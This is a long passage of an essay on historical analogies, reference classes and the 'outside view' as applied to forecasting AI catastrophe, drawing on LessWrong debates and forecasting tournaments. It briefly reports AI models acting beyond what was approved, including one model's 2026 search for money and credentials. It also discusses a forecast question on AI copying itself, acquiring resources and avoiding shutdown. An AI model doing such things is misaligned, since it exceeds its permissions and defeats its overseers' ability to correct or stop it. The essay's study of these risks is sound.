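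The name of a building is no evidence about whether intervention will work, so the students were reacting to an irrelevant resemblance. Gilovich's two other studies suggest that expertise may not prevent this. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description contained an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

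With only 42 people divided between versions, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. The students also had no colleagues to argue with, no weeks of briefings and nothing to lose. The experiment shows that a superficial likeness can affect a recommendation, but not how much such likenesses influenced the decision in 1965, because Johnson had Ball and Mansfield telling him what was wrong with his analogies.

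### Tehran, 1979

In *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (1996), the political scientist David Houghton proposed that historical analogies may be crucial to officials' reasoning even when a situation looks largely unprecedented to them. His example was the Iran hostage crisis, which began when students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979.

President Carter's advisers soon found precedents. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea had captured in 1968. Its surviving crew came home after eleven months of negotiation, so he recommended patience. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought of Entebbe in Uganda, where Israeli commandos had freed hostages in 1976. Carter negotiated for months and then tried a rescue, which failed and killed eight American servicemen.

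The *Pueblo* had already been used to support the opposite conclusion in 1975, when Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*. According to Khong, President Ford and Henry Kissinger also compared the seizure to that of the *Pueblo*, but they remembered the long negotiation over the *Pueblo* and used force to avoid another one. The hostages got out, though an accident during the operation killed more rescuers than there were hostages. Even if Vance and Brzezinski had agreed on the precedent, they could still have disagreed about its lesson.

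The students who took the hostages also had a precedent, since the United States had helped overthrow Iran's prime minister and keep the shah in power in 1953. *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006) argues that the fear of "another 1953" was especially decisive for them. Middle East Quarterly's *US Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (2006) lists other explanations that Houghton considered, such as radical ideology and a plan to trade the hostages for the shah. If Houghton is right about 1953, the students saw the hostage-taking, which seemed new in Washington, as a chance to prevent a repeat of that coup.

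Something similar happens in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky thought that nothing in economic history resembled a self-improving machine, and he compared it instead to the first replicating molecule.

### Likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May accepted that officials will always use history and tried to make them use it more carefully. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes their main exercise and a question that goes with it:

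1. When a problem comes up, list what you know, what is unclear and what you merely presume.
2. When somebody offers an analogy, list its likenesses to the present case and its differences from it. May advised people to keep talking unless they had at least three of each.
3. Ask what new evidence would make you give up a presumption.

Neustadt and May called the third item Alexander's question, after a doctor who asked something like it in 1976, when American officials were planning to vaccinate the country against swine flu. It serves much the same purpose as looking for a crux.

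Their favourite success was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers considered a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles, and somebody compared it to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Ball later claimed to have been the first. The comparison helped to turn Kennedy towards a naval blockade. He and his advisers dropped less useful comparisons, such as the one with the Suez crisis. Knowing that the missile crisis ended well makes it easy to admire the reasoning, but some of the credit may belong to luck or to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

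The 1965 debate provides a harder test of the method, though it took place two decades before the book. On 30 June, McGeorge Bundy compared the French and American wars in a memo, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He found many differences: France had been trying to restore colonial rule, while America was answering a call for help. French governments were unstable and the war was unpopular in France, while 62 percent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam. Bundy concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous".

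His facts were mostly right, but the comparison reassured him when it shouldn't have. One reason is that he compared France at the end of a seven-year war with America near the start of its own. Public support was a real difference in June 1965, but a long war removes that kind of difference. By August 1968, a majority of Americans polled by Gallup said that sending troops had been a mistake.

The memo's military ratios also depend on whom you count. Bundy gives France and its local allies 470,000 men against 350,000, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. For 1965 he gives America and South Vietnam 320,000 against at most 194,000 guerrillas and political staff, or about 1.6 to 1. But he mentions separately that North Vietnam had a regular army of over 300,000 "in the background". With that army included, the Americans and their allies are outnumbered by about 3 to 2. That ratio is too pessimistic, because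 North Vietnam couldn't have sent its whole army south, but Bundy's is right only if most of the army stayed at home.

Bundy listed far more than three differences, but he had no way to tell which of them would last and which would affect the outcome. Alexander's question might have helped. If someone had asked Bundy what would make him stop presuming that the public would stay united, the obvious answer would have been heavy casualties. Three weeks later, Ball brought a chart about that to the White House.

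The method is easy to apply to AI. According to War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, has objected to the widespread habit of treating AI as an arms race. Suppose somebody compares AI development to the race for nuclear weapons. As of late 2026, we know that several companies are nearly tied for the lead and that their models sometimes do things nobody approved. It is unclear how much stronger their unreleased models are. People who favour racing usually presume that whoever gets far ahead first will stay there.

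| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Each side fears coming second | Companies do most of the building |
| The work needs something scarce, enriched uranium or advanced chips | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it |
| The damage could reach people outside the race | A bomb doesn't choose its own means of reaching a target |

The presumption about staying ahead seems the most important entry. Even America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. If rival AI laboratories keep catching up within months, both the presumption and the argument for hurrying get weaker. The exercise turns a slogan about arms races into a claim people can check, though it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

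### How far the parallel with AI goes

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 survey called *AI is Like…*. He argues that the choice of analogy can influence which problems lawmakers notice and which rules they consider, and he warns against adopting one without reflection. His argument is close to Khong's, in which an analogy that defines the situation also suggests the remedy.

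In both fields, people rely on lessons from a few famous cases, often the last disaster. According to Khong, European leaders thought that rigid diplomacy and overreaction had caused the First World War, so they were conciliatory towards Hitler. Munich then became the lesson, and it influenced the British attack on Egypt in 1956 and the war in Vietnam. In the 1980s, critics of American policy in Nicaragua warned of another Vietnam, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a Reagan administration official, answered that the right comparison was Munich. This exchange resembles the argument between taw and Yudkowsky.

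According to Khong, specialists have found that analogies generally mislead policymakers. This should worry people who argue about AI by analogy, though perhaps less than it first seems, because scholars who want to understand government mistakes study decisions that went badly. Less is written about decisions that went well because an official remembered the right precedent, so nobody knows how often analogies help.

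Foreign policy also has advantages that the AI debate lacks. Officials in 1965 discussed only three or four conflicts, but they could have counted how hundreds of earlier wars ended, including many in which a great power fought guerrillas. Nobody can do this for the arrival of machines more capable than people. The officials got news from Vietnam every week, and within ten years they knew that the intervention had failed. The United States survived the mistake and could try to learn from it, which may not be true of a mistake about advanced AI.

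Knowing the outcome does not always settle the dispute, however. In 2009, thirty-four years after the fall of Saigon, Americans agreed that they had lost the war in Vietnam but still disagreed about what it was an example of. *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* (Brands and Suri, 2016) reports that both sides argued from Vietnam and other history when President Obama was deciding whether to send more troops to Afghanistan. Military leaders took up a book by the historian Lewis Sorley, whose lesson was that American forces could master this kind of war if they had enough time, resources and support at home. People may likewise keep disagreeing about which comparison was right after advanced AI arrives, although Yudkowsky expected that they would be able to tell by then.

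## The defence of outside views and the proposal to drop the term

By 2021, people debating AI were using "outside view" to mean much more than forecasting from the record of similar cases. That June, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, proposed in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that everyone permanently stop using the phrase. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word is to explain what you think without using it. Two years earlier, after reading the research on forecasting, Kokotajlo had decided that people should use the outside view far more. He now thought the concept was doing more harm than good, though he had nothing against reference classes.

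Kokotajlo's post opens with a remark someone had made to him, that any attempt to understand an AI takeoff must rely on outside views because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because outside views would work much better if there had already been lots of takeoffs. One reader defended the remark, arguing that with no takeoffs to study, people lack a good detailed model even more than they lack relevant past cases. Kokotajlo answered that models often work in completely new situations, and that nobody landed on the Moon by consulting a reference class. That is true, but the Moon landing relied on physics that people had tested for centuries, and nobody has a theory of takeoff that good.

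### Eight practices with one name

Kokotajlo listed eight things he remembered people calling an outside view, drawing on hundreds of conversations with dozens of people. Only one of the eight was reference class forecasting. Another was Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI would arrive, which he also put on his list of things people called an inside view. After reading the comments, he agreed that analogies belonged on the outside view list too.

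Here are six of the practices, each with an example and a question that a listener could ask:

| Practice | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | 40 percent of such teams never finished | Is this team like those teams? |
| Analogy | AI is like a new species | In which respects, and what else is it like? |
| Extending a trend | Output has grown 3 percent a year for decades | Will the causes of the trend last? |
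| Deference | Most experts disagree with you | How often are they right about such things? |
| Distrust of odd ideas | That sounds like science fiction | How many odd-sounding ideas came true? |
| Correcting for bias | Projects run late, so I'll double my estimate | Why double it? |

The planning studies support the practice in the first row. Kokotajlo mainly complained that people had transferred that practice's good reputation to those in the other rows. Cegłowski's story about the believers in robes is a clear example of this, since it relies on distrust of odd ideas.

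Correcting for bias is a less obvious case. Kahneman's method takes the size of the correction from past projects. Someone who doubles an estimate because projects run late may think his work supports them, but they have guessed the size of the correction and ignored any biases that push the other way.

Kokotajlo felt that only about 20 percent of the uses of "outside view" he heard involved a reference class. This is one person's impression, and the reader who defended the remark about takeoff had always taken the term to mean only reference classes and trends.

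### What superforecasters extrapolate

Much of the method's reputation comes from the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions from an American intelligence research agency, and each year it named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". It also ran a randomised trial of an hour's training. The training covered the outside view, probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid bias, so the trial could not measure the effect of the outside view alone.

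Yudkowsky commented on Kokotajlo's post that this success offered little support to people who compare AI with a few historical events. He said a superforecaster might take a series that has followed a straight line for 20 years, extend it by five more years with the same margin of error, and then adjust the result. He considered this very different from picking five "relevant" events that all ended the same way and announcing that a sixth will too. He applied much the same test of fit as in 2012, and called any comparison that fails it an analogy.

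He also worried that the taboo would fail because people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo was more hopeful, because he thought the words "reference class" prompt listeners to ask which class it is and why it is the best one.

Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky's distinction was a difference in kind. The commenter argued that even when you use earlier years to forecast when you'll finish your Christmas shopping, you have to choose between the last ten years, your whole adult life and every year since you were born. This seems right, but the difference in degree is enormous. Changing the number of Christmases might move the forecast by a day or two, while replacing farming with the origin of life as the reference class for AI changes the forecast completely.

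Yudkowsky's description also leaves out much of what tournament forecasters do, since a question about a coup has no straight line to extend. Kokotajlo summarised Tetlock's advice as a longer procedure:

1. Break the question into parts that are easier to estimate.
2. Find a reference class for each part, or for the whole question, and adjust the result cautiously for what you know about the case.
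3. Look for other people's views, including other ways to break up the question.
4. Repeat until further work stops helping, then combine the results.

The first step already requires some idea of how the thing works. Kokotajlo contrasted this procedure with a habit he had noticed in himself and others of making one forecast by "outside" methods and another by "inside" methods, then averaging them by intuition. He thought averaging this way was probably better than intuition alone, but he saw no evidence that it worked better than dividing the methods into two groups in any other way and averaging those.

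### Garfinkel's defence

Ben Garfinkel, who examined Yudkowsky's forecasting record a year later, defended the phrase "outside view" at length in the comments. In his experience, people who used it usually made clear which trend or experts they had in mind, and when they didn't, he could ask.

Garfinkel also thought that most of the practices had something in common. He roughly defined an outside view as statistical reasoning that makes little use of logical deduction or a causal model of the subject. Deferring to experts fits this definition, because you are relying on how often experts turn out to be right. Distrusting odd ideas fits too. If a stranger hands you a flyer claiming that the government can treat cancer with entangled particles but that politicians are hoarding them, you can reject the claim without knowing any physics, because nearly all such claims on flyers are false. Garfinkel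 left out averaging several methods, which he didn't consider an outside view.

Garfinkel argued that people still neglect outside views, because a causal argument is more interesting to make and lets them show what they know, whereas using a base rate means admitting how little they can predict. Kokotajlo asked for evidence that the average intellectual undervalues everything on his list of things people call outside views. Garfinkel pointed out that nobody had evidence that the average intellectual overvalues them either. He accepted that some people interested in AI risk relied on outside views too much.

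Garfinkel thought that Tetlock's results applied to some extent. They suggest that people who forecast complicated social events without an outside view often do very badly. If so, an outside view doesn't have to be very reliable to improve on their reasoning.

He made a similar argument about reference class tennis. Forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments also had many classes to choose from for any political event, and no clear rule for choosing. They might have chosen terribly, but the problem seems to have been manageable. He counted this as at least a little evidence in favour of reference classes, though he accepted that the freedom to choose might do far more damage elsewhere.

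This is a good reply to the claim that having several possible reference classes makes the method useless. It helps much less with AI takeoff than with forecasting tournaments, where forecasters answer many questions and soon learn the results, so they can notice and correct bad habits in how they choose classes.

#### Insect-level intelligence

Garfinkel's best example concerned a claim he had often heard a few years earlier. AI systems had supposedly become about as intelligent as insects around the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain. This seemed to imply that AI would match humans once computers matched the human brain, which might be soon.

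Garfinkel noticed that clever people had compared AI to insects before. In 1998 Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best machines of his day as insect-like in *Mind Children*, and Rodney Brooks spent part of the 1990s trying to get from insect-level robots to human-level ones. Computers became vastly more powerful over those decades, so these impressions can hardly all have been right. Garfinkel concluded that people easily see machines as insect-like if they expect to, and that they had put too much trust in the newer argument.

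Another commenter thought Bostrom was only joking about how poor early AI was. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible and that Moravec's remarks were fairly casual too. He added that the old cases would matter less once researchers carefully compared AI systems with insects, which some had begun to do.

This is how an outside view ought to work. Garfinkel used the earlier cases to ask for better evidence, and he was ready to give those cases less weight when better evidence arrived. He also identified the mistake they shared, so others could check whether the new argument repeated it.

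### Incomplete models and biased forecasters

The researcher Stuart Armstrong had asked in September 2017 what an outside view adds to ordinary statistics. In *The Outside View isn’t magic*, he imagines collecting data on many past projects, including their budgets, staff and how long their managers expected them to take. A regression, which fits an equation to the data, would then predict how long a new project will take. He thought this was plain induction, and that people need the outside view mainly to remind them that they may be making one of two errors.

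A forecast can go wrong because the model is incomplete or because the forecaster is biased. A builder who forgets that clay soil slows the digging can add soil to the calculation, but more facts about soil won't help a builder whose estimates are too short on every kind of soil. Armstrong expected people to correct incomplete models as they gained experience, but he thought that data alone rarely removes a bias.

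He argued that reference class tennis stops once somebody can explain what is going on. His example is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If an education minister rewards schools for higher test scores, schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Someone who knew only that such schemes often fail might argue about whether a school is like a Soviet shoe factory, but someone who knows why they fail can also predict when they won't. A central bank can safely target national output, because no factory manager can affect that figure enough to gain by faking sales.

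Armstrong's distinction helps explain some of the arguments about AI. taw's best defence was a claim about bias in forecasters, but some of his critics answered as though he had an incomplete model of history.

Armstrong thought that claims about bias can hold across very different eras because the same tendency to err in a certain way explains every case. He was much more sceptical of Hanson's growth modes, because there were only a few data points and Hanson might have selected them because they fit. He also thought each transition already had a decent explanation of its own. He asked whether a newly found trove of documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the farming revolution or of future technology.

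A commenter said that a large enough trove might well do so. The commenter suggested that the last few transitions may all have come from changes in how new ideas spread, such as better social learning among early humans and the printing press before the rise of industry. Armstrong replied that events can share one feature without sharing others. For example, rich people are the first to buy almost every successful invention, but this doesn't tell you what else the inventions have in common.

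The commenter was right that Armstrong had given no strong reason to rule out a common cause. But if people found one, they would forecast from it and no longer need the bare list of transitions. Claims about bias also have a weakness, because a forecaster must know the direction of the bias, and Herbert Simon and Wilbur Wright erred in opposite directions.

### Choosing a restaurant in San Francisco

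In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, instead proposed using many outside views at once. If you are visiting San Francisco and want to know which restaurant you will enjoy, you can read Yelp reviews, ask a friend, and remember that you usually like Asian food. You weight each of these by how well it tends to predict your enjoyment, and you might then choose a Thai restaurant.

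Then somebody gives you a fruit containing a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The predictions based on Yelp and Jade don't account for this, but you know how the molecule works, so you adjust the forecast and put off the Thai meal. In Muehlhauser's scheme, you use an inside view to correct the combined outside views when you understand something they leave out.

The restaurant is an easy case because you have eaten many meals and know how much to trust Jade. One reader tried to apply the advice to the arrival of AI. He wanted to give Hanson's growth modes three-quarters of the weight and current technological trends one-quarter, but said he didn't know how to do this in practice.

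Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "combination" and not "averaging". A comment under the post explains why, citing work on machine learning by Monteith and colleagues. The usual Bayesian average allows for doubt about which model is right but assumes that exactly one of them is. Suppose that one model gives an event a 20 percent chance each time and another gives it 60 percent, and that you start with equal weights. The event then happens 80 times in 200. The evidence favours the second model by a factor of

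(0.6/0.2)⁸⁰ × (0.4/0.8)¹²⁰ ≈ 111

so the average ends up forecasting almost 60 percent. A fixed half-and-half mixture would have forecast 40 percent, which is what happened. When both models are wrong, updating the weights can lead you to the less bad one and away from a mixture that beats both.

This matters for AI because advanced AI may be partly like a growth transition and partly like the arrival of a new designer. The updating method described earlier, in which classes gain or lose weight as their predictions succeed or fail, assumes that one class is correct. But takeoff will provide only one outcome, and learning the right mixture of classes requires many.

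Another reader asked whether choosing and combining outside views is itself an inside view. Somebody answered that it is, and that choosing a single favourite because it gives the answer you want is one too. A third person suggested fixing the list of views before asking the question. That would stop people from picking classes to suit a conclusion, though the classes on the list could still be irrelevant.

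#### Who saw 2004 coming?

Muehlhauser's example of a good inside view came from computer chips. For decades, chips had become steadily faster at carrying out steps one after another. This stopped around 2004 for physical reasons, and he suggested that a well-informed inside view was the best way to predict such changes. A commenter suspected hindsight and asked whether anyone had predicted this one beforehand.

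A researcher working for Muehlhauser looked into this. As transistors shrink, more current leaks through them, which wastes power and produces heat. Engineers had described part of the problem in 1974, and a 1995 paper projected that leakage would remain manageable until 2004. The industry's 2001 roadmap warned that progress could stall as early as 2003. Engineers had therefore understood the mechanism and got the timing about right, but the researcher found only warnings that progress might stop, and no predictions that it would.

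The same roadmaps kept projecting rapid gains. The 2005 edition projected that chip speeds would rise by about 17 percent a year until 2022, and the 2007 edition cut this to about 8 percent. The roadmaps called these figures targets, so the people who wrote them may not have believed them. Robert Dennard, who co-wrote the 1974 paper, told the researcher that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

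The episode supports a modest version of Muehlhauser's claim. Engineers who understood chips knew what could end the trend and roughly when, which nobody could have learned from the trend itself. But they couldn't tell whether someone would find a way round the problem, as people had so often before.

### A permanent taboo?

Muehlhauser had also suggested the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since "the" makes one class sound like the only candidate. Garfinkel made the same suggestion in 2021 and admitted that he had recently used "the outside view" himself.

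The post making Kokotajlo's stronger proposal came sixteenth in LessWrong's vote on the posts of 2021, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. But Alex Altair, who reviewed it for that vote, thought its main point was wrong and far too absolute. He said that remembering to take an outside view had often made his own beliefs more accurate, and that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" without anyone giving up those words. As he understood it, people taboo a word to remind themselves why they formed the concept, and can then use the word again. He wanted the post to advise people to consider saying something more specific, and to ask what others mean when they say "outside view".

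Kokotajlo called this version very sensible but stood by his own. Somebody asked Altair for cases where "outside view" works better than a more specific phrase. Kokotajlo answered that the short phrase would save time if everybody agreed on its meaning and the category were useful, but he doubted both.

Another reviewer had liked the post but kept using the phrase "outside view". They thought that looking for patterns differs from looking at mechanisms, and that it helps to know which one an argument relies on. But they agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view had made the argument sound stronger than it was.

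Altair's milder advice seems better, because most of the benefit comes from the follow-up question. If Hanson and Yudkowsky had observed the taboo in 2008, Hanson would have had to say that he was projecting from three changes in the growth rate, and Yudkowsky that he was comparing AI with two earlier events. Readers could have seen at once how few cases each man had, and neither could have cited studies of Christmas shopping as support. But different wording would not have settled their disagreement about whether a self-improving machine is more like a factory or a first replicator.

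People have kept using the phrase anyway. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, uses it while arguing that AI is making old base rates obsolete for personal ambitions. According to the post, you will aim too low if you estimate your chances from people who founded companies or did research without AI, because although you can still fail completely, you could now achieve far more than they could.

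A young mathematician replied that AI sped up his work by a factor of 1.25 at best. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so his figure is probably out of date. A more lasting problem is that a founder's rivals have the same tools. If most companies fail because others beat them, better tools for everyone might not improve anyone's odds.

The post doesn't help readers choose a reference class for AI risk. Its warning that a class can stop being valid when the causes behind it change is the Lucas critique applied to careers. The post also tells readers to give up their old reference class but then offers them another, the people who lived through the invention of writing, the industrial revolution and the rise of computers.

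## Ways to test rival classes, and what the tests have shown

Most people in the AI debate picked one reference class and defended it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff instead collected the classes he thought plausible, put numbers on each and combined them. The document won second prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, for the best challenges to its own views about AI.

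### Mammoths and car recalls

Freitas-Groff used five reference classes that bear on human extinction. The table gives his average estimate from each for the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

| Class | What he counted | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Extinctions so far, which is none | 3.9% |
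| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Recorded accidents, extrapolated | 0.07% |
| Other known threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks and so on | 0.005% |

Deciding what belongs in a class changed the answer as much as choosing the class did. About half of all species of very large animals, such as mammoths, died out in the millennia after humans arrived. If humans are the only species counted as newly intelligent, the extinction rate is 50 percent. But there are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, the other seven had never caused an extinction. Counting all eight as newly intelligent lowers the rate to 6.25 percent, and counting all 450 or so primates lowers it to 0.11 percent.

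The inventions have a similar problem. No invention has wiped us out, so Freitas-Groff used a close relative of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

He counted the threatening inventions in several ways. His figures imply nine broad categories on one count, which gives 5 percent, and 81 separate inventions on another, which gives 0.6 percent.

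He also had to guess how fast AI would act, since humans took thousands of years to kill off the large animals. He gave half the weight to the possibility that AI moves at the pace of a biological species, in which case the human record implies no extinctions within 50 years. He gave the other half to the possibility that AI does as much thinking in those 50 years as humans had done in their whole history.

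Then he had to combine the results. An ordinary weighted average gave a 3.75 percent chance of extinction within 50 years. A weighted geometric average of the same estimates gave 0.03 percent, which is more than 100 times lower. For small probabilities, the geometric average is roughly

*G* = *p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × *p*₃^*w*₃ × …

where each *p* is an estimate and each *w* its weight. Suppose one class gives 10 percent, another gives 0.001 percent, and they have equal weight. The ordinary average is about 5 percent, because the larger number swamps the smaller one. The geometric average is 0.1 percent, halfway between them if you count in factors of ten. The ordinary average makes sense if you think one of the classes is right and don't know which. The geometric one makes more sense if you think of them all as rough measurements of the same quantity. But a single estimate of zero drags a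 geometric average down to zero, so Freitas-Groff had to replace his zeros with the next smallest number he had.

The weights given to the classes matter even more. Using only the class of intelligent species gives 6.7 percent, while using only the other known threats gives 0.005 percent, about 1,200 times less. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species and the next most to the other threats, because he thought those two were the most informative. He called the exercise rough, invited readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet, and warned that none of the distributions he had fitted to AI accidents passed a statistical test.

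He also found the charge that this is only reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning", since some classes are more plausible than others and the list at least shows which ones you must rely on to get a high or low number. He is right about the second point. Only two of the figures behind his 50-year averages are above one half: the share of large-animal genera (groups of related species) that vanished after humans arrived, and the share of car models recalled within 50 years. Anyone who thinks doom is more likely than not must therefore rely on the large-animal extinctions or bring in an argument from outside the list.

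A list like this can't show that any class on it is wrong, because it uses only events that everyone already knew about. It doesn't seem to have changed many minds either. One of the contest's organisers at Open Philanthropy said that the winning entries as a group hadn't changed the judges' views much.

### Putting the two sides in a room

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is one of the researchers, tried to get people with opposite views to persuade one another. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest in 2022 between 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers. The contest rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

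By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group had persuaded the other much. Open Philanthropy thought the results were the best recent challenge to its views on AI and gave the institute $75,000.

Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. Scott Alexander suggested in July 2023 that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough to absorb them. The institute had already run a smaller project on AI alone that April and May. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find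 out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer.

The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. The sceptics read essays on the danger and questioned specialists from places such as DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

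They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or a collapse that leaves the human population tiny or desperately poor for at least a million years.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4 was released. Only one of the six mentioned a reference class, after learning more about how often other species died out when humans arrived.

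The two sides understood each other's arguments. When the institute asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, the sceptics' account of the worried case closely matched the worried participants' own, and vice versa. This is fairly good evidence that a clearer explanation wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, at least for people like these. But there were only 22 participants, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed so strongly. They also found the worried group largely through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

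### Whose job is it to prove the case?

The two groups began from different past cases. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to disappear within a lifetime. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

Each side challenged the other's starting point. One worried participant thought base rates wouldn't help much if AI made the economy grow by 15 percent a year. Another said that because different reference classes gave such different answers, nobody should start out extremely confident, which counts against starting at 0.1 percent. A sceptic whom the report calls Blake asked whether any society had ever tried to drive cockroaches extinct. People kill the ones in their kitchens, but nobody hunts down the rest.

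The cockroach is a good counterexample because it belongs to the reference class that the worried group uses. It's a less intelligent species that has done very well alongside humans. But cockroaches thrive in the places we build, so the example doesn't rebut Tegmark's point about rainforests. It weakens the worry about an AI that hates us more than the worry about one that wants our land and materials for something else.

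The groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. One sceptic complained that nobody had given a convincing reason to be confident that a superintelligent AI would decide to eliminate or subjugate humans. Blake wrote that the other side's best argument was that sceptics hadn't given a convincing reason to dismiss the danger Bengio described, of an AI that seeks control whatever its goal. If each side waits for the other to prove its case, both can keep their views indefinitely.

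The same thing happened with an argument about the number of steps. Many sceptics pointed out that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong. A worried participant agreed that this was one of their best arguments, but thought that survival requires a long series of things to go right. To see why it matters, suppose that an outcome needs seven steps and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all seven is

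0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

The chance of catastrophe is 21 percent if the seven steps lead to catastrophe and 79 percent if they lead to safety. The arithmetic is sound either way, so the forecast depends on which outcome you expect unless something interferes. Someone who starts from slow change expects survival, while someone who starts from the mammoths does not.

### Looking for questions that would settle it

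The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on a few dozen. For each question, people gave the chance of a yes and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the answer were yes.

The best crux was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models operating in the real world can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25 percent.

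The report works through a typical pair, Blake and a worried participant called Yael. Blake began with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe and Yael with 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go up to 0.22 percent and Yael to 30.5, so they'd be further apart than before. If it didn't, Blake would stay at about 0.2 and Yael would come down to 19.4. Their combined forecast for a yes was about 22 percent, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

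0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best question found would therefore close about one point of the nearly 23-point gap, or roughly 5 percent. The report's slightly different measure of disagreement gives 5.35 percent. Most of the reduction would come from the worried side becoming less worried if nothing happens.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't also think it more than 10 percent likely that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1 percent or more, because then their estimate should already be above 0.1 percent. So sceptics like these can't expect the answer to any single question to change their estimate much, even if a surprising answer would.

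The wording of the questions was also a problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked whether avoiding shutdown meant starting a new copy when somebody turned one off, or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Claude Mythos 5's search for money and credentials in 2026 resembles one part of the METR question, but the question requires all three abilities.

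Several other results say something about reference classes:

- The question that told each group most was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Worried participants would relax a lot if three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't move at all, so this question was likely to widen the gap.
- Six questions made no difference to the median person on either side. One asked whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030.
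- A longer-term question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The worried median was 43 percent and the sceptical one 2 percent. But of the 22 participants, ten thought that such growth would be a bad sign for humanity's survival, eight thought it would be a good sign, and four saw no connection.

The growth question would have been an excellent test of Hanson's growth modes, which predict a year of such growth. It is almost useless for testing whether AI is dangerous, because if growth takes off, some people will conclude that AI has become dangerously powerful, and others that we must have learned to control it.

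The groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, and the median member of the worried group gave 40 percent. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, and forecasts about speed are easier to check.

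### Scoring the forecasts

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by 2025. The forecasters did badly on the questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
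| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

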